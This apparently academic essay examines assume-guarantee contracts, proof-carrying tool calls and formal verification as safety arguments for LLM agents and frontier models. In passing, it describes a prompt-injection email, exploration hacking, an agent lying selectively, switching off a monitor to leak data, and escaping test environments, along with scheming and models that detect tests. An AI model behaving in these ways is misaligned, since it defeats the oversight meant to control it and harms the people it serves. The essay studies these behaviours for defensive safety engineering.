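*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a checker of this kind called ContrAgent. The agent is the component in an assume-guarantee contract, and its behaviours are the sequences of tool calls it can make. Both the assumption and the guarantee consist of simple tests joined by words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". A test might check whether the agent has called a certain tool, whether an amount exceeds a limit, or how many calls the agent has made so far. An ordinary program can evaluate these tests, so the checker doesn't use a language model.

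One of their examples is an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. During a run, ContrAgent marks the contract "idle" once its assumption has failed for good, "fail" if the guarantee has failed for good and the assumption has not, and "active" otherwise. The table illustrates this for a limit of 500 euros, with an added rule that the agent must send a confirmation email after every refund.

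| Latest event | Value | ContrAgent's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to refund 300 euros | Active | Allows the call |
| The agent asks to refund 700 euros | Fail | Blocks the call |
| The policy service returns no valid limit | Idle | Blocks the run at this point |
| The agent has issued a refund but not yet sent the email | Active | Allows further calls |

In the general theory, a contract permits any behaviour once its assumption fails. ContrAgent is stricter during a run, because it also blocks when an assumption fails. When it scores a finished run, it attributes such a failure to the environment, not the agent.

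The last row shows a limit of blocking. The agent could still send the email later, so ContrAgent does not stop it. If the session ends without the email, the value becomes "fail" only in the scoring afterwards. Xiao and colleagues prove that blocking and scoring agree when the assumption holds for the whole run and the guarantee is a safety property, which an agent can violate only at a definite moment.

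On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with language models acting as judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails, and its checks took orders of magnitude less time per call. It also always gives the same verdict on the same run, which a language model may not. But its verdicts are only as good as the contracts, and an action that no contract mentions will pass. The assumption about the policy service is also hard to check. ContrAgent can test whether a reply contains a limit in the right format, but not whether the limit is correct. If somebody has typed 5,000 into the service's database instead of 500, the reply looks valid and the agent may refund up to ten times the correct limit.

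### A proof before every tool call

Whoever writes rules for tool calls must work out in advance which calls could cause harm. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that this can be much harder than saying what harm is. It is easy to say that a car should not crash, but hard to list every situation in which accelerating would cause a crash. In their design, the parties state only what must remain true, and before each tool call the agent must supply a proof that the call will keep it true.

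The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the agent finds the proof and nobody has to trust the agent. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents, checks each proof and performs the call if the proof is correct.

In the main example, a family's own AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Their contract has three constraints:

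- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a prompt that both parties fixed when they signed. The Airlock holds a separate 300 euros, which it pays to the agency once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

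In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. It books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later the agent tries to follow an email telling it to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects the call because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock can reject both calls without detecting the agency's motive or recognising the email as a trick.

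To state what the agent must prove, write C(s) for "the constraints hold in state s". A state is the contract's record of spending, bookings, ratings and disclosures. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(s, s′) means that a call starting in state s may pass through or end in state s′. The agent must prove two things about the call:

1. There is at least one state s′ with D(s, s′).
2. Every state s′ with D(s, s′) satisfies C(s′).

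The agent may not see the whole record, so it has to prove both conditions for every state that satisfies C and matches what it can see. The proof must also allow for changes that could happen while the Airlock checks it. Condition 1 excludes calls that the model does not cover. Without it, a call with no modelled outcome would satisfy condition 2 vacuously, just as every component satisfies a contract whose assumptions nothing can meet.

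Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book the second night for 1,050. It can prove that the total of 1,950 is within the budget because the booking amount in this contract includes all fees. If the tool's model allowed a fee of up to 5% on top, the total could reach 2,002.50 euros, and there would be no proof that the booking stays within the budget, even if this hotel never charged a fee. A cautious model protects the family but also prevents some harmless bookings.

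### From the record to the world

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints on the record always hold while the contract is in force, whatever the agent requests. But the record could be wrong, and the family cares about the money that leaves its account. Another theorem covers safety in the world and relies on the first six of these named assumptions. Adding the seventh, isolation, extends the theorem to every possible agent.

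| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements |
| A2, coverage | The tools' models include everything that can happen to the record during a call |
| A3, initialisation and control | The Airlock starts the contract in a state that meets the constraints, and its own actions keep it there |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its specified procedure and runs exactly the call that the proof is about |
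| A5, fidelity | The record remains a valid description of the world |
| A6, adequacy | If a valid record meets the constraints, the world is safe in the sense that the parties defined |
| A7, isolation | The agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs |

None of these conditions concerns the agent's intentions or abilities. But without isolation, coverage and fidelity would depend on which agent was running, because an agent with its own access to a mailbox could delete messages while a tool was reading them. Isolation lets engineers study the tools and services once and reuse the results for any agent.

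Fidelity and adequacy do the work that Zave and Jackson gave to facts about the world, which connect what a machine does to what its customers want. For the budget, the connection is a chain of inequalities:

actual charges ≤ limits in the payment instructions ≤ amounts in the record ≤ 2,000 euros

The agent proves the last inequality, call by call. The middle one holds if the payment program records every instruction before sending it and nobody else can issue instructions from the account. Engineers can prove that the program records each instruction before sending it. The first inequality requires the payment provider to respect the limit in each instruction. If the recorded total is 1,980 euros and the provider overcharges by 50, the family pays 2,030, even though every proof is correct.

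Fidelity also depends on what an entry in the record means. A booking entry that means "the hotel confirmed this room" stays true after the hotel cancels, but one that means "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false, even though nobody changed the record.

Engineers can sometimes prove adequacy too, but only for the definition of safety that the parties wrote down. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. Every call could satisfy this contract and the trip could still be useless. Similarly, the parties agree to treat the language model's hotel rating as the truth, so the contract guarantees a recorded rating of 7 but does not guarantee that the hotel is good. The theorem does not assume that the model is accurate, but the family still bears the consequences of an inaccurate rating.

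Building all this for every new contract would take a lot of work, so the paper divides tools into reusable modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Engineers prove coverage and fidelity for each module separately. They can combine the results if neither module causes changes that the other's proof rules out, a requirement that Jones's rely and guarantee conditions also address. For example, a merchant might collect an earlier payment while a booking call is running, so the payment module's proof has to allow for charges that arrive while that module is waiting.

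### Proved, assigned, mitigated or accepted

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the assumptions as a safety case. The first six lie directly below the claim that the world is safe, and more specific conditions support them. Each condition gets at least one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An argument derives the condition from stated premises | The payment program records each instruction before sending it |
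| Assigned responsibility | A named party undertakes to maintain the condition and must support this with evidence | The hotel honours a reservation until it expires |
| Mitigation | Tests, checks or monitoring make a failure less likely or less harmful | A program compares the hotel's reply with the request before recording it |
| Accepted risk | The parties know that the condition may fail and go ahead anyway | The written definition of safety may leave out something the family wants |

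This is more informative than an assumption in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows only that the author offers no support for it. The travel contract shows whether someone has proved a condition, promised to maintain it, or decided to proceed without it.

The labels can still lead a reader who stops at the upper level of the paper's diagram to overestimate how much the engineers have proved. Fidelity has the label for a proof because it follows logically from the conditions beneath it, but some of those conditions are promises by hotels and payment providers. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a party's agreement to answer for a failure does not replace evidence that the failure won't happen. If the hotel cancels and pays compensation, the family still has nowhere to sleep. The paper assigns its labels only as an illustration, so nobody has yet shown what such a safety case would look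 like for a real payment provider with real evidence.

The formal part is better supported. The paper comes with definitions and proofs in the proof assistant Lean, in a public repository that matches them to its results and states the assumptions of each. Lean can confirm that safety follows from the assumptions, but not that a given provider respects its limits or that a given sandbox has no gaps.

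The paper also doesn't measure whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents find the proofs in time, or whether they finish useful work at an acceptable cost. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that a test should report completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected every call would never break a contract. Their theorems cover a single agent under a single contract, and guarantee that the contract will begin to close by its deadline but not that the agent will succeed. ContrAgent has benchmark results but no theorem about what happens outside the record of tool calls.

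### No crash on any input under 64 MB

An agent's tools depend on software libraries to read emails, images and compressed files. If a library can crash or overwrite memory when it reads a malformed file, the model of the tool may be wrong, and so may every proof that relies on coverage. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the start-up Theorem used the language model Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries.

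Anthropic started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it, and stated the tests' expected outcomes as formal properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked them. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed. One of these, in the library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

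According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. Written as a contract, the result for one entry point is:

- **Assumption:** The input is under 64 MB and arrives through this entry point. The program has a single thread, contains all its library code in one file and has a fixed amount of memory. The RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system behave as in the model.
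- **Guarantee:** The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Suppose the travel agent's mail tool uses one of these libraries to read attachments. To cite the proof in their safety case, the engineers have to show that each of its conditions holds for the tool.

| Condition of the proof | Claim that the safety case needs | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
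| Input under 64 MB | The tool rejects larger attachments before the library reads them | A size check, which engineers can also prove |
| The same entry point | The tool uses the library in the way the fuzz test does | Code review, or a new proof for the tool's own calls |
| The same program | The installed program is the one in the proof | A comparison of the compiled files |
| Modelled processor and Linux | The real computer behaves like the model | Tests of the model against the hardware |

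For most users, the argument would fail at the last two rows. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem's observation that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and with a more complicated standard C library. Claude also changed the code of some libraries to remove bugs, so a company that still has the old version cannot use a proof about the repaired one. The repairs still help everyone who installs them, whatever processor they use.

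Leip works at the security firm Zellic, which together with V12 has published a Lean proof for an x86 program with that more complicated C library. This setup is closer to an ordinary computer, but the proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that the operating system grants certain memory requests, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem also doesn't rule out a crash during startup.

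Even if all the conditions hold, the mail tool needs the library to do more than avoid crashing. The library could read 12 June in a hotel's confirmation as 6 December and then exit normally. The record would be wrong, and the agent could then correctly prove statements about a booking that does not exist. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the library reads files correctly.

### When proofs become cheap

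In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change the economics of formal verification, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. This has largely happened. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the difficult part is now choosing what to prove, how to model the program and what to assume.

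Language models can write formal descriptions that pass automated checks but don't match what they are meant to describe. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the textbook version of the underlying protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real code. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements were accepted by the proof assistant, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

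An assumption can make a false claim provable. In one example, researchers gave a model the incorrect statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's formal version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version is vacuously true and a proof checker would accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Gacek and colleagues had seen students do something similar in their work on microwave ovens.

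Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, connects the problem to the number of proofs. When a proof took experts years, their reputations depended on proving something important, and other researchers examined the proof and built on it. Nobody can give that attention to every proof now that there are perhaps a thousand times as many. Keles wants people to say which properties they have proved and what a reader still has to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified".

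A proof about a program may not cover the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified data-compression program. The test exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which the program ran. The proof did not cover the runtime.

Leip is more optimistic because nobody needs to read the proofs, however long they are. People have to examine the proof checker and the model of the computer only once and can then use both for many programs. They still have to review the statement about each program, but it is much shorter than the proof. Proofs about compiled programs also remove the need to assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly. Keles accepts this advantage but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since people still have to check the large models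 of the processor and of Linux.

Leip's argument works well for the parts that many programs share. One model of a RISC-V machine served all 239 entry points, so a week spent testing that model benefits them all. The argument works less well for conditions that differ between users, such as whether a mail tool limits the size of attachments. A short statement can also be hard to get right, as the one-line example with 3ˣ shows.

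In the braking example, a proof of the controller removed most of the doubt that tests had left, but a near-perfect proof would have removed hardly any more. Proofs that take less work to produce therefore help most with software that was previously too much work to verify. Engineers can also use them to verify more of the system, such as the mail tool's size check or the program that records payments. The payment provider's promise not to overcharge would remain an assumption, because it concerns what a company will do.

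## Do contracts help in safety cases for frontier AI models?

The travel agency's contract is manageable because the agent can affect the world only through a few tools, and engineers can model each one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model may advise a patient, repair a company's software and help train its own successor, so its environment includes almost anything people connect it to. Researchers have nevertheless tried to write safety arguments for such models, and some want those arguments to rest on proofs.

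### A world model as an assumption

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification whenever the world behaves as the model describes, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

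This is close to an assume-guarantee contract. The assumption A contains the behaviours that the world model allows, the guarantee G contains those that the specification accepts, and the verifier shows that M ∩ A ⊆ G for the AI system M. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to allow too many behaviours rather than too few where the designers are unsure. These requirements correspond to the condition E ⊆ A, which, as with the delivery vehicle, needs evidence about the real world.

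The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0, nobody has written a model down, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 3 uses models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 uses models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world, so in a contract, A would contain every behaviour. No braking controller could reach level 5, because in some possible worlds the road is too icy for the car to stop in time.

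Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because they think tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on the inputs in use resembling the test inputs, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during testing. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers still rely on measured strengths and safety margins.

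A guarantee can also wear out quickly. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the paper puts the probability that the system meets its specification for n steps at no less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 1,000, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, which take less than 17 minutes at one second each. Even these figures require ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the bound from adding up doubts applies, and it gives no assurance after 1,000 steps.

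### Dickson's objections and the reply

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no strong proofs in the near future about how AI systems behave in the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not fail because of faults in its own code. The check did not cover the landing itself, or a defective transistor in the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

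A harder example is a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

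Nora Ammann, who works with Dalrymple, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be imprecise and still be true. A proof can rely on a temperature staying below 50 degrees without anyone predicting its exact value. The delivery vehicle's contract likewise assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² rather than an exact figure. Widening such a range makes the assumption easier to support but the guarantee harder to prove.

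To check whether the virus could enter a human cell, Ammann would model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none of the virus's proteins could help it enter, it cannot infect people. This check does not require simulating a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It proves less than Dickson's example requires, because it covers only cell entry. Dickson mentions that someone could also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

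An even narrower guarantee would be that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could try to prove this about the machine's software. The safety case would still assume that everything on the list is safe, and a biosafety board could be responsible for that assumption.

Ammann and Dickson partly agree about where the approach is useful. Ammann accepts that it does not suit problems that depend on particular individuals' decisions, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. She recommends it for fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and for securing software and hardware. Dickson also expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment. They disagree about how far and how soon the method will spread beyond such cases. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much more than with models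 and specifications. Experience with easily produced software proofs supports that distinction so far.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. Moving the problem is worthwhile if the new statement is easier to check than the old one. The new statement was easier to check on the Flushing line, because an inspector could compare the wiring with a drawing. For a claim such as "this medical advice will harm nobody", it is hard to think of a world model that would be easier to check than the advice itself.

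Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and to do that it must be able to predict the world. But this shows only that the AI system could have such a model, whereas people need one they can audit. They also warn that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. They suggest allowing for a whole set of possible human behaviours and proving the system safe for each. The more the AI system can influence people, the larger that set has to be.

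### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

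Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple came to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon be able to do most of this, so the agency cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to software tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

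Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. A world model is also easiest to write for cybersecurity, because it mostly has to describe computers. A verified firewall would make a city's water supply safer from an AI-assisted attack, but it would not show that any frontier model is safe.

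Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people examine those specs and assumptions, for instance by finding hidden assumptions and surprising cases. It has also taken up another of Dickson's objections, that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise judges formal evidence partly by whether the verified model matches the system engineers built. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats these limits as part of what makes a proof meaningful, provided others can inspect them.

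### Two conditions of a safety case based on debate

No one has yet proved that a frontier model is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines an argument for honesty that relies on how the model was trained. The model in question is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

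In debate training, copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which has argued better. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it, so that training rewards honesty. The safety case makes four main claims: the agent has become good at debate; an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest; the agent will not become much less honest during deployment, while training continues; and its work can tolerate some errors.

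Two of the conditions behind these claims could enter a contract as follows. The owners are illustrative.

| Condition | Sentence someone can check | Owner | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | During training, the agent tries good debating strategies often enough for training to reward them | Training team | Tests on models deliberately built to hold back |
| Tolerance of errors | No small set of false results can cause serious harm | Managers who assign the agent's work | Review of each type of task, independent repetition of important results |

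The condition about exploration could fail through "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on avoiding this problem, but they admit that researchers know very little about how serious it is or how to prevent it. The training team would therefore be responsible for a claim that it currently has no reliable way to support. Buhl and colleagues suggest building models that hold back on purpose and using them to test possible fixes. Such tests would be useful, but they could cover only the ways of holding back that the researchers had thought to build.

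The condition about errors looks more like an ordinary engineering assumption. Suppose ten of the agent's 10,000 results are false, and a false result would cause serious harm in only five of the 10,000 cases. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 0.5%. If the agent chooses when to lie, the chance could be 100% at the same error rate. Showing that the agent is mostly honest is therefore enough only for work in which no single result matters much. Buhl and colleagues list high-stakes work as an open problem.

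They also list systematic human error. If human judges share a blind spot, a debater can exploit it to win with a false answer, and more training would make the debater better at doing so. If a contract stated that "the judges make no systematic errors", reviewers would at least know what they have to investigate, though not which errors to look for.

### A component that can act on its own assumptions

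A capable model may search for the cases in which an assumption fails, either because training has rewarded any strategy that succeeds or because the model has goals that its developers did not intend. Rain, for comparison, does not become more likely because a vehicle's brakes are weak. If a model does search for such cases, failure rates from ordinary use can greatly understate the danger, as they do for the agent that chooses when to lie.

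Ammann discusses one such case, in which a model hides something dangerous inside an answer that passes verification. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model could then influence the world only by giving the answer or withholding it, a choice that carries at most one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one acceptable answer, so she also suggests limiting how much information the model's choice among them can carry. The wider approach is meant for models that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, and a developer would need evidence that this assumption holds for its model.

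A contract also needs a boundary between the component and its environment. For a frontier model, the component could be the trained network alone, the network with its instructions and filters, or a whole agent with its tools. If it is the network alone, "the filter stops requests for help with weapons" is an assumption about the environment. If the component includes the filter, its developer has to show, as part of the guarantee, that the filter works. If the filter is another copy of the same network, the same weakness could make both fail.

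If a component can make its contract's assumption false, it can satisfy the contract without providing the guarantee. For example, an agent's contract might assume that a monitor is running and guarantee that no confidential data leave the company. If the agent switches off the monitor and then sends out the data, it still satisfies the contract, because the assumption no longer holds. The theory excludes such cases by requiring that a component not constrain its environment, but an agent with access to the monitor's computer does not meet that requirement.

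Engineers can repair this contract by adding "the agent never switches off the monitor" to the guarantee. They could support the new guarantee by proving that the sandbox gives the agent no access to the monitor, which is a claim about ordinary software. The isolation assumption for the travel agency's agent has the same purpose. The repair works only for the parts of the environment that the engineers know the agent can reach.

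*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. An agent that breaks out acts in a larger environment than its testers assumed. A contract for the test might not have mentioned the outside systems, because nobody expected the agent to interact with them. The committee lists enforceable containment and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

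A model can also change its surroundings without breaking any rule. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that using powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so designers should expect the conditions of use to drift from the test conditions. This is a particular risk for the debate-based safety case, because its agent does AI research and continues to train during deployment. If its tasks included work on the training software, the agent could alter the process that is supposed to keep it honest. The company would then have to recheck the assumption about training after every such change, or deny the agent access to that software.

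### What safety engineers would change

Some safety engineers think that safety arguments about frontier models start in the wrong place. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, observe that most of these arguments focus on what a model can do, apart from any particular use. Google DeepMind, for instance, has described a dangerous capability as significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and can obtain the materials, so Habli and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model does not produce such harm on its own.

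Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument therefore places claims about a model inside a safety case for the whole system. One part covers ethical trade-offs, such as whether a safety measure is unfair to some users. Another covers the wider system, including redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. Further parts cover single-purpose and general-purpose models. For an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, the clinical claim that it avoids recommending the wrong drug has to connect with the technical claim that training penalised such recommendations.

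This structure suits contracts, because the argument about the hospital can rely on a claim about the model as a guarantee. But a developer who sells access to thousands of companies does not know most of the systems that will contain the model, much like a supplier who develops a car part before knowing which car will use it. The developer could publish the conditions under which its safety claims hold, and each hospital or bank would have to check that it meets them. This would not protect against a customer who intends to cause harm and has no reason to respect the conditions.

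*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises what it calls alignment safety cases, which argue that a frontier model is under control or lacks dangerous abilities. It objects that many of these cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. In any other safety-critical industry, it would not be enough to argue that testers found nothing wrong with the finished product. The paper also criticises a published argument that goes from test evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no reasoning in between.

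Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. They mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce the rate of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. A named person at the company could accept the remaining risk. But this figure comes from tests, and a model that recognises tests might scheme more often elsewhere. The person who accepts the risk therefore also accepts an assumption about how well the tests represent real use, and the record should state that assumption.

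The paper's example is a GSN argument that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazards, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and gives evidence from development, release and later monitoring. This is a basic illustration, and a real version would need a separate claim that no other hazard could cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for modest software. That doubt is reasonable for proofs about the networks themselves, but it applies much less to the sandboxes and access controls around them, where AI has already made proofs easier to produce.

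### The conditions that developers have to report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires something close to a list of assumptions. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the models that pose the greatest risks. For each of these, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report.

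The usefulness of this will depend on how precisely developers word the conditions. People could disagree about when a condition like "the model becomes much more capable" has been met. A condition like "the model completes more than half of a named set of hacking tasks" works like a safety performance indicator, because a measurement can show that the justification has failed. The duty also covers only "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, meaning those that somebody could have been expected to think of, so a developer could comply in full and still omit the condition that matters.

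Developers already publish a good deal about their models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and companies release system cards that describe a model's risks and the measures against them. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of parts of a safety case for more dangerous future models. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, which it judged to be very low but not completely negligible. However, the reports under the EU Code go to the AI Office, and the Code requires public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to learn which conditions a developer has listed or notice when one occurs.
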